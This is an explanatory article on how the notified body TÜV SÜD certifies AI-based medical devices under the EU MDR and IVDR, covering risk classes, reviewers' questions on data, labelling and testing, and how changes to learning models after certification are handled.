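# How TÜV SÜD assesses medical devices that use artificial intelligence

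## What a notified body does, and TÜV SÜD's role as one

TÜV SÜD Product Service is a certification company in Munich that checks medical devices before their makers sell them in the European Union. It does so as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to check products against EU law. Some of these devices use machine learning. Their developers had a computer derive the software's rules from examples, such as thousands of X-rays with a known diagnosis, instead of writing the rules by hand.

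With few exceptions, a medical device needs the CE mark before it can go on sale in the EU. The manufacturer affixes the mark itself to declare that the product meets the applicable EU law. The maker of a walking frame can do this without any outside check, but most makers of medical software cannot, because EU law ranks devices by risk and ranks software rather high.

### The regulations and their risk classes

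The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) covers most medical devices, including software. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) covers tests on samples from the human body, such as blood or tissue, and the software that interprets them. The MDR has four classes, which a European Commission reform proposal describes as low risk (I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). The IVDR also has four, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Software that searches images of tissue samples for cancer would fall under the IVDR, in class C.

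Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, reproduced on the German website Lexaris, determines the class of software. The class depends on what could happen to a patient if somebody acts on the software's output, regardless of how the software produces that output. A trained model and a hand-written formula with the same purpose therefore fall in the same class. The examples below come from an earlier version of the official guidance on classifying software, which the European Commission hosts.

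| Class | What falls into it under Rule 11 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III | Information for decisions on diagnosis or therapy that may cause death or irreversible harm to health | Image analysis that guides treatment of acute stroke |
| IIb | The same, where the decision may cause serious harm to health or a surgical intervention; also monitoring of vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | An app that analyses the heartbeat and alerts a doctor to abnormalities |
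| IIa | All other information for decisions on diagnosis or therapy; other monitoring of bodily processes | Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor |
| I | All other software | An app that calculates fertile days for a couple who want a child |

Under the MDR, manufacturers can do without a notified body only for class I devices, according to slides by BVMed (2026), the German association of medical technology companies. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, maintains that some software still belongs in class I. But Rule 11, as worded, puts software that informs a diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and this includes nearly every medical product for which machine learning is attractive. The Commission's reform proposal, which is still going through the legislature, would change Rule 11.

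### From application to certificate

Suppose a small company has trained software to flag hospital chest X-rays that show signs of lung disease, so that a radiologist reads them first. The company first writes down the device's intended purpose, including its medical use, patients and users. This statement determines the device's class. Under the official guidance, the class depends on how much the software's output contributes to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that helps to triage patients is in class IIb if their condition is critical, and in class IIa if it is serious but not critical. A tool that looks for a collapsed lung would therefore be in class IIb.

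Radiology software has been certified in both class IIa and class IIb. According to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures EU Medical Device Regulation certification*, Qure.ai holds a class IIb certificate for software that helps clinicians find abnormalities on chest X-rays and several other kinds of scan. The Viennese company contextflow obtained a class IIa certificate for its radiology software. If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about the class, the national authority decides.

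The company then applies to a notified body of its choice. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) forbids it to apply to a second one at the same time and requires it to disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. The application includes a draft declaration of conformity, a description of the company's quality management system and a plan for monitoring the device once it is in use. The notified body checks that it is designated for this kind of product and has qualified staff to assess it, quotes a fee and signs a contract. It can then start the conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product and its maker meet the legal requirements.

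Auditors visit the company to examine its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests, sells and monitors its products, and to check whether staff follow them. Manufacturers commonly base this system on the standard ISO 13485 and use IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. *MD CoDe* (Prinz, Narten and colleagues, 2025), a guide co-written by a TÜV SÜD employee, notes that standards are voluntary. However, following a standard that the EU has formally harmonised with the regulation gives the manufacturer a presumption of conformity. For the X-ray software, auditors might ask who may release a new version and how the company controls the contractors who label its images.

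Other specialists review the technical documentation, which is the manufacturer's file of evidence on the device's design, risks, tests and clinical performance. For class IIb devices, they don't have to review every product's file. The regulation requires them to review at least one representative device from each generic group before certification, and further samples in later years. If a company has only one product, that product is therefore always reviewed. The reviewers rely mainly on the manufacturer's own test results, but they can require more tests. IG-NB and Team-NB, the German and European associations of notified bodies, have collected the reviewers' questions about machine learning in a joint questionnaire.

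This review includes a clinical assessment. The company writes a clinical evaluation, which gathers the studies and other data on how the device performs with patients. A reviewer with clinical expertise judges whether the data support the intended purpose and records the conclusions in a separate report. Even a large study may have tested a different use. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The Next Web pointed out in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that the study Vara presents as its foundation covered 463,094 women but tested the software as a support for radiologists, who chose whether to use it. The notified body, which Vara has not named, may have had better-matched evidence in the file, and Vara's technology chief cites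 seven years of monitoring in practice. Outsiders cannot check this, because the file and the assessment are confidential.

The notified body then issues or refuses the certificate, and the people who decide must not have carried out the assessment. A class IIb certificate covers less than many buyers probably assume. The X-ray company would receive the same type of certificate as TÜV SÜD's *EU Quality Management System Certificate (MDR)* for B. Braun Avitum, a maker of dialysis equipment. In it, TÜV SÜD certifies that the manufacturer has established, documented and implemented a quality management system for certain categories of device. Only class III devices and some implants receive a further certificate for the technical documentation of the individual product. Although a class IIb certificate rests on a review of product files, it formally certifies the company's system.

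The company can now sign its declaration of conformity, register the product and put the CE mark on it, with the notified body's four-digit number beside the mark. Auditors return at least once every twelve months and make at least one unannounced visit every five years. If they find that the company no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. Larger changes to the device need the notified body's approval. The certificate is valid for at most five years, and renewal requires a new assessment.

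The manufacturer keeps most of the responsibility throughout. The notified body decides whether the evidence is good enough for a certificate, and whether it remains so. It does not design the device, and it has no say in whether a hospital should buy it. Prinz and colleagues stress that the manufacturer is responsible for the product's compliance and even has to work out which laws apply. The manufacturer also runs post-market surveillance, which is the planned collection and review of data on a device already in use, and reports serious incidents to the national authorities. For example, the manufacturer is supposed to be the first to notice if the X-ray software starts to miss tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner.

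### TÜV SÜD Product Service, number 0123

TÜV SÜD began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and is now a testing group with close to 28,000 employees. Its subsidiary TÜV SÜD Product Service has the notified body number 0123. When the MDR replaced the older directives, every notified body had to apply for designation again. *TÜV SÜD Becomes Second NB to be Designated Under EU MDR* (Brennan, 2019) reports that TÜV SÜD applied in November 2017, underwent a joint assessment in April 2018 and was designated in May 2019, a few months after the British body BSI became the first. Its designation under the IVDR was still pending then. TÜV SÜD must have received it by October 2020, when, by its own account, it issued the first certificate under that regulation.

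A notified body is designated for particular types of device and technology, and software has its own codes. TÜV SÜD says it is one of the few notified bodies designated for every scope, and it lists artificial intelligence among the technologies for which it accepts new customers. The group has a second notified body for the MDR, TÜV SÜD Danmark, with the number 2443. According to TÜV SÜD, the Danish Medicines Agency designated this body in April 2024, and software is one of its main fields. An AI device that the group has certified may therefore carry either body's number.

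There is little information about TÜV SÜD's size and capacity beyond its own publicity. In a 2024 press release, the company said that its medical and health services had more than 600 employees in Germany and more than 1,400 abroad, and that it had hired over 800 experts in recent years. It also claimed to have cut its approval times by 20 per cent since 2021. These figures cover the whole medical business, and only a small fraction of the staff may be able to review a machine-learning model. Newer staff numbers exist only for the group as a whole. The company's claim to have free capacity also dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how long a manufacturer would wait in late 2026.

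The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 notified bodies designated under one or both regulations. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers the 41 designated members of the European association, reports 17,260 certificates under the new regulations by the end of 2025. Two members had issued more than 1,000 each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. TÜV SÜD may well be one of the two, but the association does not name them.

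There is also no public list of the AI devices TÜV SÜD has certified, and the known names come from manufacturers. Ada Assess, for example, is a platform that asks users about their symptoms and directs them to suitable care. Its manufacturer, Ada Health, reports that TÜV SÜD Product Service reviewed the company's audits, technical documentation and clinical studies before the platform received its class IIa certificate. The company calls the platform AI-powered, a term that can also cover methods other than machine learning.

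No device based on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, has turned up under TÜV SÜD's number, 0123. Such devices can obtain certificates, though. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) describes Prof. Valmed, a class IIb tool that answers doctors' questions on diagnosis and treatment by searching a database of validated medical sources. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, helped with the project, but its press release does not name the notified body, so it does not show whether TÜV SÜD was involved.

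TÜV SÜD's competitor BSI (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had completed 50 reviews of AI systems under the two regulations in about two years, for products ranging from MRI technology to dental software. The figure is marketing too, and it doesn't measure how rigorous the reviews were, but it gives a rough idea of how much practice BSI's reviewers have had. No comparable count from TÜV SÜD has turned up, so the same estimate can't be made for its reviewers.

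### The manufacturer pays its own examiner

An obvious objection to this arrangement is that notified bodies depend on fees from the manufacturers they assess. A manufacturer chooses its notified body and can take its next product to another. BIOPRO, a German agency for the health industry, describes notified bodies as competitors for customers in a consolidating market, and TÜV SÜD's advertising fits that description. In its 2024 release, TÜV SÜD said it would aim to reply to enquiries within 48 hours and stressed how much time to market matters to manufacturers. It also advertised fixed prices at its Danish body. This advertising shows that TÜV SÜD thinks its customers want speed and fixed prices, and a reputation for refusing certificates would not help attract them. It doesn't show that TÜV SÜD's reviewers are lenient, since a slow review can be just as careless as a fast one.

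Defenders of the system reply that the state oversees notified bodies. In Germany, the ZLG, an authority of the federal states, designates and monitors them, according to Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, an advice centre for businesses. Experts from the Commission and other member states join the ZLG to assess applicants at their premises. This joint assessment was a hurdle in the early years. Brennan reports that when TÜV SÜD received its MDR designation, 39 bodies had submitted complete applications and 27 had been through their on-site assessment, but only two had a designation.

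Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, a notified body may not advise manufacturers on the design of the devices it assesses, and it may not tie the pay of its managers and assessors to the results of assessments. It must also publish a list of its standard fees. On 4 May 2026 the Commission added Implementing Regulation 2026/977, which sets uniform requirements for notified bodies' quality management and assessment procedures.

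These rules address the simplest form of the objection, that a manufacturer could buy a favourable result. They do less to counter the incentive to win repeat business, which affects the company as a whole rather than any one reviewer's salary. The limits of the ban on advice are also unclear. TÜV SÜD offers manufacturers "structured dialogues" before they apply and speaks of supporting them in early development. Discussing what the law requires is legitimate and probably saves everybody time, but the company does not explain in that release where such discussion ends and advice on the product begins. Finding out whether commercial pressure affects the results would require comparing the files that different notified bodies accept and reject, and those files are confidential.

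Some safeguards may also become weaker. TÜV-Verband, the lobby group of the TÜV companies, warned in its July 2026 press release *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. In December 2026 it complained that the health committee had missed the chance to correct the plans and that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association represents companies that sell those checks, so I would discount its alarm somewhat. But I think it has a point about unannounced audits, because they are among the few checks for which a manufacturer cannot prepare.

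## What evidence reviewers ask for when a device uses machine learning

The MDR requires medical software to perform repeatably, reliably and in line with its intended use, but it has no rules specific to machine learning. Abtin Rad, TÜV SÜD's global director for functional safety, software and digitisation, wrote a white paper on this gap, which the company published in August 2021. In TÜV SÜD's press release, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2021), Rad warned that the gap made approval harder for manufacturers and could put patients at risk.

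According to an article from about the same time in MedTech Intelligence, a trade magazine, no standards or official guidance covered this either. So manufacturers worked out for themselves how to develop such models properly, and notified bodies worked out how to test them.

The usual ways of checking software were not enough for neural networks. Other people can check rules that a programmer wrote by hand, but it is mostly impossible to trace how much each input contributed to a neural network's result. MedTech Intelligence describes a pneumonia risk model that rated high-risk patients as insignificant cases. One of its developers, Rich Caruana of Microsoft, advised against using it because nobody understood how it worked internally.

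Reviewers can't read such a model line by line, so they rely on tests, which depend on data. MedTech Intelligence stressed that manufacturers must validate a model on data independent of the training data. A split of roughly 80 to 20 was common, but notified bodies would ask manufacturers to justify any ratio. Unrepresentative data can cause bias. One US system, for example, recommended Black patients for special care programmes less often than other patients with the same health risks. People who label thousands of images make mistakes, which a model can reproduce. An attacker can also alter an image in ways that no person would notice. When researchers made tiny changes to the input of six AI methods for reconstructing MRI and CT images, the results were badly distorted, and some lacked tissue structures.

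TÜV SÜD staff made several of these points elsewhere. Udofia, a director in its medical health service, named hidden bias, labelling errors and overfitting as risks. Overfitting means that a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. In *Safe AI in medicine*, a Plattform Lernende Systeme interview from the time of the AI Act negotiations, Rad added the risk that doctors may trust the software blindly.

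Some guidance on machine learning is now available. Team-NB and IG-NB's joint questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), cites a 2022 specification for measuring how well a model classifies, a 2023 guide to risk management for machine learning in medical devices and a 2024 series on data quality. The notified bodies cautioned that general AI standards fit medical devices only to a limited extent.

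The Medical Device Coordination Group, which has representatives from all member states, has also published guidance on how the device regulations relate to the AI Act in MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (2025). Three German authorities then announced a roadmap on the same subject in Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026). IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), drafted by an international forum of regulators, covers the whole life of an AI device.

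### Where the questionnaire comes from

The questionnaire is older than most of these documents. *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) provided a checklist for use until a harmonised standard existed. Two TÜV SÜD employees, Abtin Rad and Andreas Purde, co-wrote it. IG-NB released the first public version of its own questionnaire, numbered version 2, on 6 November 2020.

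The joint questionnaire of 2024 has nearly the same chapters as the guideline, in the same order, and many of its questions are the guideline's requirements rephrased as questions. The German notified bodies very probably worked from the guideline, although the questionnaire does not cite it.

IG-NB kept revising its version until it reached 5.1. The University of Marburg's reading list, *Begleitliteratur zur tabellarischen Übersicht*, dates one edition to June 2022. In August 2022 the MDCG asked notified bodies for common guidance to help manufacturers apply, and on 14 November 2024 IG-NB and Team-NB adopted their joint version 1. Version 1.1 followed on 10 December. Team-NB (2026) still listed version 1.1 as active on 30 June 2026, so the full revision for the AI Act that Team-NB (2024) had promised was not out by then.

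TÜV SÜD helped draft the questionnaire from the start, though it isn't the company's own document. In 2021 the company said it had assisted with IG-NB's checklist. The joint version names 33 authors, including Purde and Rad, but not their employers. Rad was still at TÜV SÜD in March 2023, when *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices* (Küfner, Rad and colleagues, 2023) listed who wrote IG-NB's sister questionnaire and where they worked. Udofia recommended the checklist to manufacturers as an interim route to approval. How closely TÜV SÜD's reviewers follow it in individual assessments is not public.

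### Staff, purpose and risks

Version 1 has almost 190 numbered questions, and the first ones are about staff. Reviewers ask whether the manufacturer has listed every role that deals with AI, and whether its records show that the people in those roles have the necessary skills. A company might employ excellent programmers but nobody who can tell whether a set of patient data is skewed. Reviewers ask the same about any contractors who provide expertise.

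Next, the manufacturer has to state which parts of the device's intended purpose depend on AI and describe the patients, including those for whom the device is unsuitable. The company from the previous section makes software that flags chest X-rays with signs of lung disease. If it doesn't specify the patients' age, a hospital might use the software on children, so nobody can judge whether a model trained on adults is good enough.

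The manufacturer also has to set numerical targets based on the device's purpose. Johner and Molnar illustrate this with software that helps radiologists find cancer. If the aim is for 95 per cent of the radiologists who use it to detect the cancer, the manufacturer might require the algorithm itself to find 97 per cent of cancers. Without such a target, a company could train a model and then declare whatever performance it achieved to be sufficient.

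In the questions on risk, reviewers ask whether the device needs AI. The manufacturer should list alternative methods and show that the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risk from AI. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the software is unavailable, if someone uses it on the wrong patients or if an attacker tampers with the training data.

One question is whether a device's predictions change the outcomes they predict. Suppose software predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors treat the patient earlier as a result. If the patient then recovers, the prediction looks wrong in the records. Retraining the model on those records could teach it to stop giving useful warnings. Team-NB and IG-NB suggest observing an unaffected control group where necessary.

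### Data and labels

Manufacturers must state how many records they used and explain why that number is enough. They must also justify their data sources and explain why the data represent the target population, where appropriate by comparing them with official statistics or registries. For example, data from one university hospital may cover mostly severe cases, so a model trained on them could perform poorly in a small hospital that refers such patients elsewhere.

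Reviewers also ask whether the manufacturer has ruled out label leakage. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". It leaks if something else in the data reveals it. Johner and Molnar mention skin cancer photographs that always include a ruler, and data sets in which all the severe cases come from one hospital. A model can then learn to recognise the ruler or the hospital. It would do very well in a test with the same flaw but fail on patients when that clue is missing.

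Eight questions cover labelling. Reviewers ask how many people assigned the labels, what training they had, and how the manufacturer checked their competence and the correctness of their work. They also ask how the manufacturer monitors whether these people remain able and willing to do the job. This matters because labelling is tedious and, as Johner and Molnar point out, paying by the record can reward haste. They suggest mixing in records with known labels without telling the labellers, and giving the same records to several people to see whether they agree.

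The most reliable label may require an invasive biopsy or an expensive scan, so the company might label the chest X-rays with a radiologist's opinion instead. Under the 2019 guideline, it would have to justify this choice, because a model trained on radiologists' opinions also learns to miss what they tend to miss.

### Training and evaluation

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and measure the final performance on the test data. Team-NB and IG-NB ask for the ratio between the sets, the reasons for it, and an explanation of how the manufacturer kept the test data out of training and validation. A model can do well on images it was trained on by memorising them. Even if the model never trains on the test images, the test result will overstate its performance if developers keep adjusting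 the model until that result improves.

The 2019 guideline was more specific, requiring manufacturers to document how they kept the development team away from the test data and how they kept all records of one patient in the same set. The second precaution matters because scans of the same person look alike, so a model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Neither requirement appears explicitly in the joint version, although a competent reviewer would presumably raise both under the general question.

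Manufacturers also have to justify their final choice of model, in particular why they did not use a simpler one that is easier to interpret. Without that justification, doctors may be given a complex model whose errors are harder to spot and which may be no more accurate. For tabular data, such as laboratory values, the notified bodies suggest showing which values led to an individual result and how those values would have to change to alter it.

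Team-NB and IG-NB also ask for test results, both overall and separately for different features of the data. This question appears twice in slightly different words. To see why the separate results matter, suppose the X-ray company tests its software on 200 patients who have the disease, using images from two types of scanner.

| Scanner type | Diseased cases | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
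| A | 160 | 152 | 8 | 95% |
| B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Both | 200 | 184 | 16 | 92% |

The overall figure of 92 per cent would meet a target of 90 per cent, but the software misses one patient in five on scanner B, compared with one in twenty on scanner A. Half of all the missed patients come from the fifth of cases scanned on B. The overall figure is high only because most of the test images came from scanner A. A hospital with equal numbers of both scanners could expect about 87.5 per cent if its patients were otherwise similar, and a hospital with only scanner B could expect 80 per cent.

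The figure for scanner B is uncertain because it is based on only 40 cases. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 89 per cent, while that for scanner A runs from about 90 to 97. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but nobody can tell from these data whether the software is slightly or seriously worse on scanner B. The earlier question about the number of records matters here because 200 cases may be enough overall but leave too few in a subgroup. The company could collect more images from scanner B and retrain the model, or it could exclude that scanner from the intended use.

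The evidence would also have to show how the software performs on healthy patients. Software that flagged every X-ray would be useless, even though it would find 100 per cent of the diseased cases on both scanners.

### Instructions, users and clinical benefit

If the company keeps scanner B, the instructions for use should describe the weakness. Reviewers check that the instructions list factors that can reduce performance and name any patients, data or uses for which the device is unsuitable. This information helps keep hospitals from using the software where nobody has shown that it works.

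Other information is less certain to reach the hospital, which may therefore know much less about the evidence than the reviewer did. The manufacturer has to describe the training data, the model and the quality criteria in the instructions only "if useful". Johner and Molnar had included all of these without that condition. The notified bodies also don't ask whether the manufacturer has published its test results.

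For usability, the manufacturer should test whether users understand the software's results and whether they check them or trust them blindly. A radiologist who stops looking closely at X-rays that the software hasn't flagged will miss whatever the software misses. The manufacturer could test this by giving radiologists some images with deliberately wrong results and counting how many errors they catch.

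In the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer must show that the device achieves its expected benefit, judged against acceptance criteria set in advance. A model can be accurate on stored images without helping anyone, for instance if its warnings arrive after the radiologist has read the X-ray. The manufacturer must also justify applying clinical data from one group of patients to another, and explain whether a new clinical study is needed. The questionnaire then covers monitoring after sale, including whether new data still resemble the training data.

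### Processes instead of pass marks

The list includes no minimum sensitivity or minimum number of images. Team-NB and IG-NB say that they set requirements for the manufacturer's processes, not for its products, because a device is safe only if its manufacturer controls every phase of its life cycle. Johner and Molnar also argue that testing alone is insufficient and that a general figure for the amount of data is hardly possible, since it depends on how noisy the data are and how rare the disease is. Some of the techniques also suit only certain kinds of model.

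It makes sense not to prescribe one number for every device, because a sensitivity of 80 per cent might be welcome in a test for a disease that doctors usually overlook and unacceptable in one that replaces a reliable method. But the manufacturer proposes its own targets, so two notified bodies could accept different levels of performance for similar devices. The main check on this is that manufacturers must derive their targets from the state of the art. Under the 2019 guideline, they must also be able to defend a device that is no better than the alternatives.

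A process review can also miss poor data if the company has carefully documented how it collected them. The questions on test results and clinical benefit reduce this risk, but they concern tests that the manufacturer ran. None of the questions involves the notified body running the model on its own images, although the MDR lets it require further tests. In the interview, Rad described the notified body's review as objective and free from market interests. That may be true of the reviewers' judgement, but the test data, though independent of the training data, are not independent of the company applying for the certificate.

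The questionnaire isn't binding and isn't presented as complete. Still, a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore it, since the people who wrote it work for the kind of organisation that will assess the device. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, has based a guide for small companies on the notified bodies' questions, with suggestions on how to address and document them.

Some of the notified bodies' most important technical questions have the weakest legal basis. Five of the eight questions on labelling cite no law or standard, and neither do the last six of the eleven on evaluating the model, including the one about choosing a simpler model. The notified bodies present the questions as their own view of best practice. A manufacturer could argue that it has no duty to follow advice without a legal source. But it would still have to show that its software performs reliably, which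 would be hard without being able to explain who labelled the data and how.

The questions also fit some kinds of AI better than others. The suggested quality measures are for software that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. The question about why a "pretrained" model suits the task would apply to a device built on a large language model, but none of the suggested measures are for free text. The manufacturer of a tool like Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions, would have to propose its own definition of a good answer, and the reviewers would have to decide whether to accept it.

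## How software that changes after certification is treated

A notified body bases its certificate on tests that the manufacturer ran before sale. With machine learning, manufacturers have an incentive to keep improving the software after sale by training it on data from the hospitals that use it. This training changes how the software performs, so the original test results gradually stop describing the product in use.

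How serious this is depends on who changes the model and when. A locked model is a trained model that doesn't change until the manufacturer releases a new version. If the company with the chest X-ray software sells a locked model, a hospital that submits the same image in January and in June gets the same result both times. The company can still collect new images, retrain the model in its own offices, and test it before releasing it to hospitals as version 2, which is also locked.

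A continuously learning system is a device whose model updates itself from data it processes in use. Suppose the radiologists at one hospital keep dismissing one kind of shadow, and the software learns to stop flagging it. The next patient with such a shadow gets a result from a model that nobody has tested. Udofia, the TÜV SÜD director, called this ability to adapt the greatest challenge in assessing the safety of AI devices. A device that isn't "locked" may carry different risks in use than it did during development.

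### Which learning systems are "certifiable"

*Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023) quotes version 4 of IG-NB's questionnaire, from June 2022. In it, the German notified bodies called "static AI" certifiable in principle, but "dynamic AI", which continues to learn in the field, "not certifiable in principle", because the manufacturer must verify and validate the system. The rule against dynamic AI may always have allowed exceptions, since slides by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) give it as "generally not certifiable". For a static "black box" model, the notified body would decide case by case.

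In the joint 2024 version, Team-NB and IG-NB say that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that update their models by learning in the field. Notified bodies currently do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to ensure safe operation "within the scope of the validation described in the technical documentation". The 2024 version also drops the labels "static" and "dynamic" and makes certification a case-by-case decision for every AI device. The notified bodies' objection is now a lack of sufficient proof, which a manufacturer might be able to supply, whereas in 2022 they treated learning in the field as incompatible with validation.

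The document does not list the measures that would satisfy the exception, but its other questions give some idea. Reviewers ask how the manufacturer keeps the outputs within the validated range, whether it has set operational limits such as a maximum dose, and what the device does when a self-test fails. The X-ray company might let its software adjust only the threshold for flagging an image, between two values that the company tested before sale. If millions of the model's parameters could change freely, no test before sale could cover all the possible results.

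Alternatively, the software could test each new state of the model on a fixed set of images and return to the previous state if the new one did worse. This would be close to ordinary retraining, except that a program would decide whether to release the update. It is unclear whether reviewers would accept either design. Prinz and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that no continuously learning system had approval as a medical device for the EU market, and no later example has turned up.

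TÜV SÜD's own position is known only indirectly, through the two employees who helped write the questionnaire. In its 2021 press release, TÜV SÜD praised devices that adapt quickly and optimise their performance in real time, and urged manufacturers to monitor them rigorously after release. Neither the press release nor Udofia's article states whether the company would certify such a device. Its competitor BSI (2025) advertises technical analysis for devices with "living and learning AI", but this does not mean that BSI would certify them.

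### Changing a certified device

The manufacturer first judges whether a change could affect the device's safety or performance. If it could, the manufacturer must inform the notified body. According to *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an article by two Hogan Lovells lawyers, the notified body then decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or whether it can review the change alone and issue a supplement to the certificate.

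Strictly speaking, this rule applies only to devices whose technical documentation has its own certificate. The X-ray company's class IIb certificate covers its quality management system, so the company falls under a parallel MDR rule on substantial changes to that system or to the range of products it covers.

Before the company submits a change, ISO 13485, the quality management standard, requires it to evaluate how the change affects the device's intended purpose, safety and performance. The company also has to decide which tests will show that the change worked as planned, and update its risk analysis. For a retrained model, reviewers would presumably want to see the new data and the test results of both versions. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer keeps its data sets, model and training code under version control and can reproduce its test results. Without this, a company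 may be unable to show which data produced which version.

The MDR sets no numerical threshold for when a change becomes significant. Team-NB and IG-NB refer to changes that "exceed a threshold", but they don't give one. Prinz and colleagues cite examples from 2014 guidance under the older directives. Under that guidance, a change to an algorithm that affects diagnosis or therapy was substantial, as was adding or removing an alarm, but a minor change to the look of the user interface was not.

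They also cite an article by Zinchenko and co-authors, who applied the same approach to AI. In that article, both a better recognition rate and compatibility with data from another manufacturer's equipment count as significant changes. A company needs approval even to improve its product, because somebody else has to check the evidence that the change is an improvement.

### An update that may have made things worse

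Suppose the X-ray company retrains its model. The old version found 460 of 500 diseased cases, or 92 per cent. The new version finds 445 of another 500, or 89 per cent, so it looks three points worse. But both figures depend partly on which patients happened to be in the sample. For two independent samples, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.036,

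or about 3.6 points. The true change could therefore plausibly be anything from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6, and the test cannot show whether performance fell.

A company that wanted to release the update could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant fall. A smaller test would make this even easier, as the table shows for the same two percentages.

| Diseased cases per version | Margin of error | Plausible true change |
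|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 points | from 11.1 points down to 5.1 up |
| 500 | 3.6 points | from 6.6 points down to 0.6 up |
| 1,500 | 2.1 points | from 5.1 to 0.9 points down |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | from 4.1 to 1.9 points down |

A safer rule would allow the update only if the test rules out a fall of more than, say, two points. This update would then fail at every test size in the table. The company has to fix that tolerance before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose seven points and pass with 500 cases. It also has to fix the size of the test. If the true rates were 92 and 89 per cent, a test with 500 cases per version would detect the fall only about 37 per cent of the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,500 cases per version. If the company can test one retrained model after another, one will eventually pass by luck.

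Running both versions on the same 500 images can help show whether performance has declined. If the new version missed the same 40 cases as the old one and 15 more, the decline would be clear. If the new version found 25 of those 40 but missed 40 others, the result would still be uncertain. Old images also can't show how well the software works with a new scanner.

### Approving changes in advance

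The company could settle these numbers with the authority before the first sale. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed this for AI in a 2019 discussion paper. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan before it approves the device, and changes within the plan then need no new approval. Prinz and colleagues describe the details based on a 2023 draft, and according to Hogan Lovells the FDA has since issued guidance on such plans. The MHRA, the British regulator, also supports such plans in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, although UK law does not yet formally provide for them.

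Prinz and colleagues proposed that notified bodies do the same under the present MDR. In their example, emergency department software checks brain CT images for blocked vessels. The manufacturer plans to let the model learn from images taken with a second manufacturer's scanner during the first six months of use. The plan sets criteria for image quality, requires radiologists to review the new images, and includes an automatic alarm if performance falls below a critical value. The notified body finds the change significant but considers the safeguards sufficient and approves it in advance. Letting the model learn from a patient group outside the plan would require a new assessment.

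The MDR requires software to be repeatable. If that means the same input must always produce the same output, no learning system can comply. Prinz and colleagues argue that software only has to be repeatable between one change and the next, since otherwise even a security update would break the rule. This reading is sensible, but it was a recommendation that authorities and notified bodies were free to ignore.

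Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change does not count as one if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the initial assessment. According to Hogan Lovells, the joint guidance by MDCG (2025) and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board recommends reading the MDR's rule on changes in the same way. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, an explanation of this guidance, adds that a substantial modification under the AI Act and a significant change under the MDR remain separate concepts, so manufacturers still have to check a change against both.

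The guidance is not binding. Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will follow it, because a body that fails to assess a change may later face liability. When the article appeared, the EU had no instructions on what such a plan must contain.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would also alter how the AI Act applies to medical devices, would add change plans to the MDR. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without notice, those it can make without prior approval, and those that need prior approval. The manufacturer and notified body would agree on a predetermined change control plan "where appropriate". Until the reform becomes law, a manufacturer has to persuade its notified body to accept such a plan.

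### Do the rules keep devices out of date?

Taylor Wessing argued in October 2023 that under the present rules the maker of a continuously learning device would have to report changes constantly, which is impracticable, and that data from the field could greatly improve the software. SPECTARIS and other German industry associations have asked the EU to provide for such systems. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* goes further and describes static models as dangerous in themselves, because by the time somebody notices that a model has deteriorated, it is too late, and the hospital has to stop using it until an update arrives.

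*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) also cites a finding that only 2 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices were reported as updated with new data. This is weak evidence against the European rules, because the figure is from the United States and covers only reported updates. Some companies may also choose not to update their devices because they don't want to pay to collect and label new images.

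A European manufacturer may also retrain its model as often as it likes, as long as it submits significant changes for review, which takes time and money. BSI says the AI part of an initial assessment usually takes two days, so examining the model itself need not be slow. The rest of the review and any waiting add to that time, and there are no public figures for how long TÜV SÜD takes to review an update.

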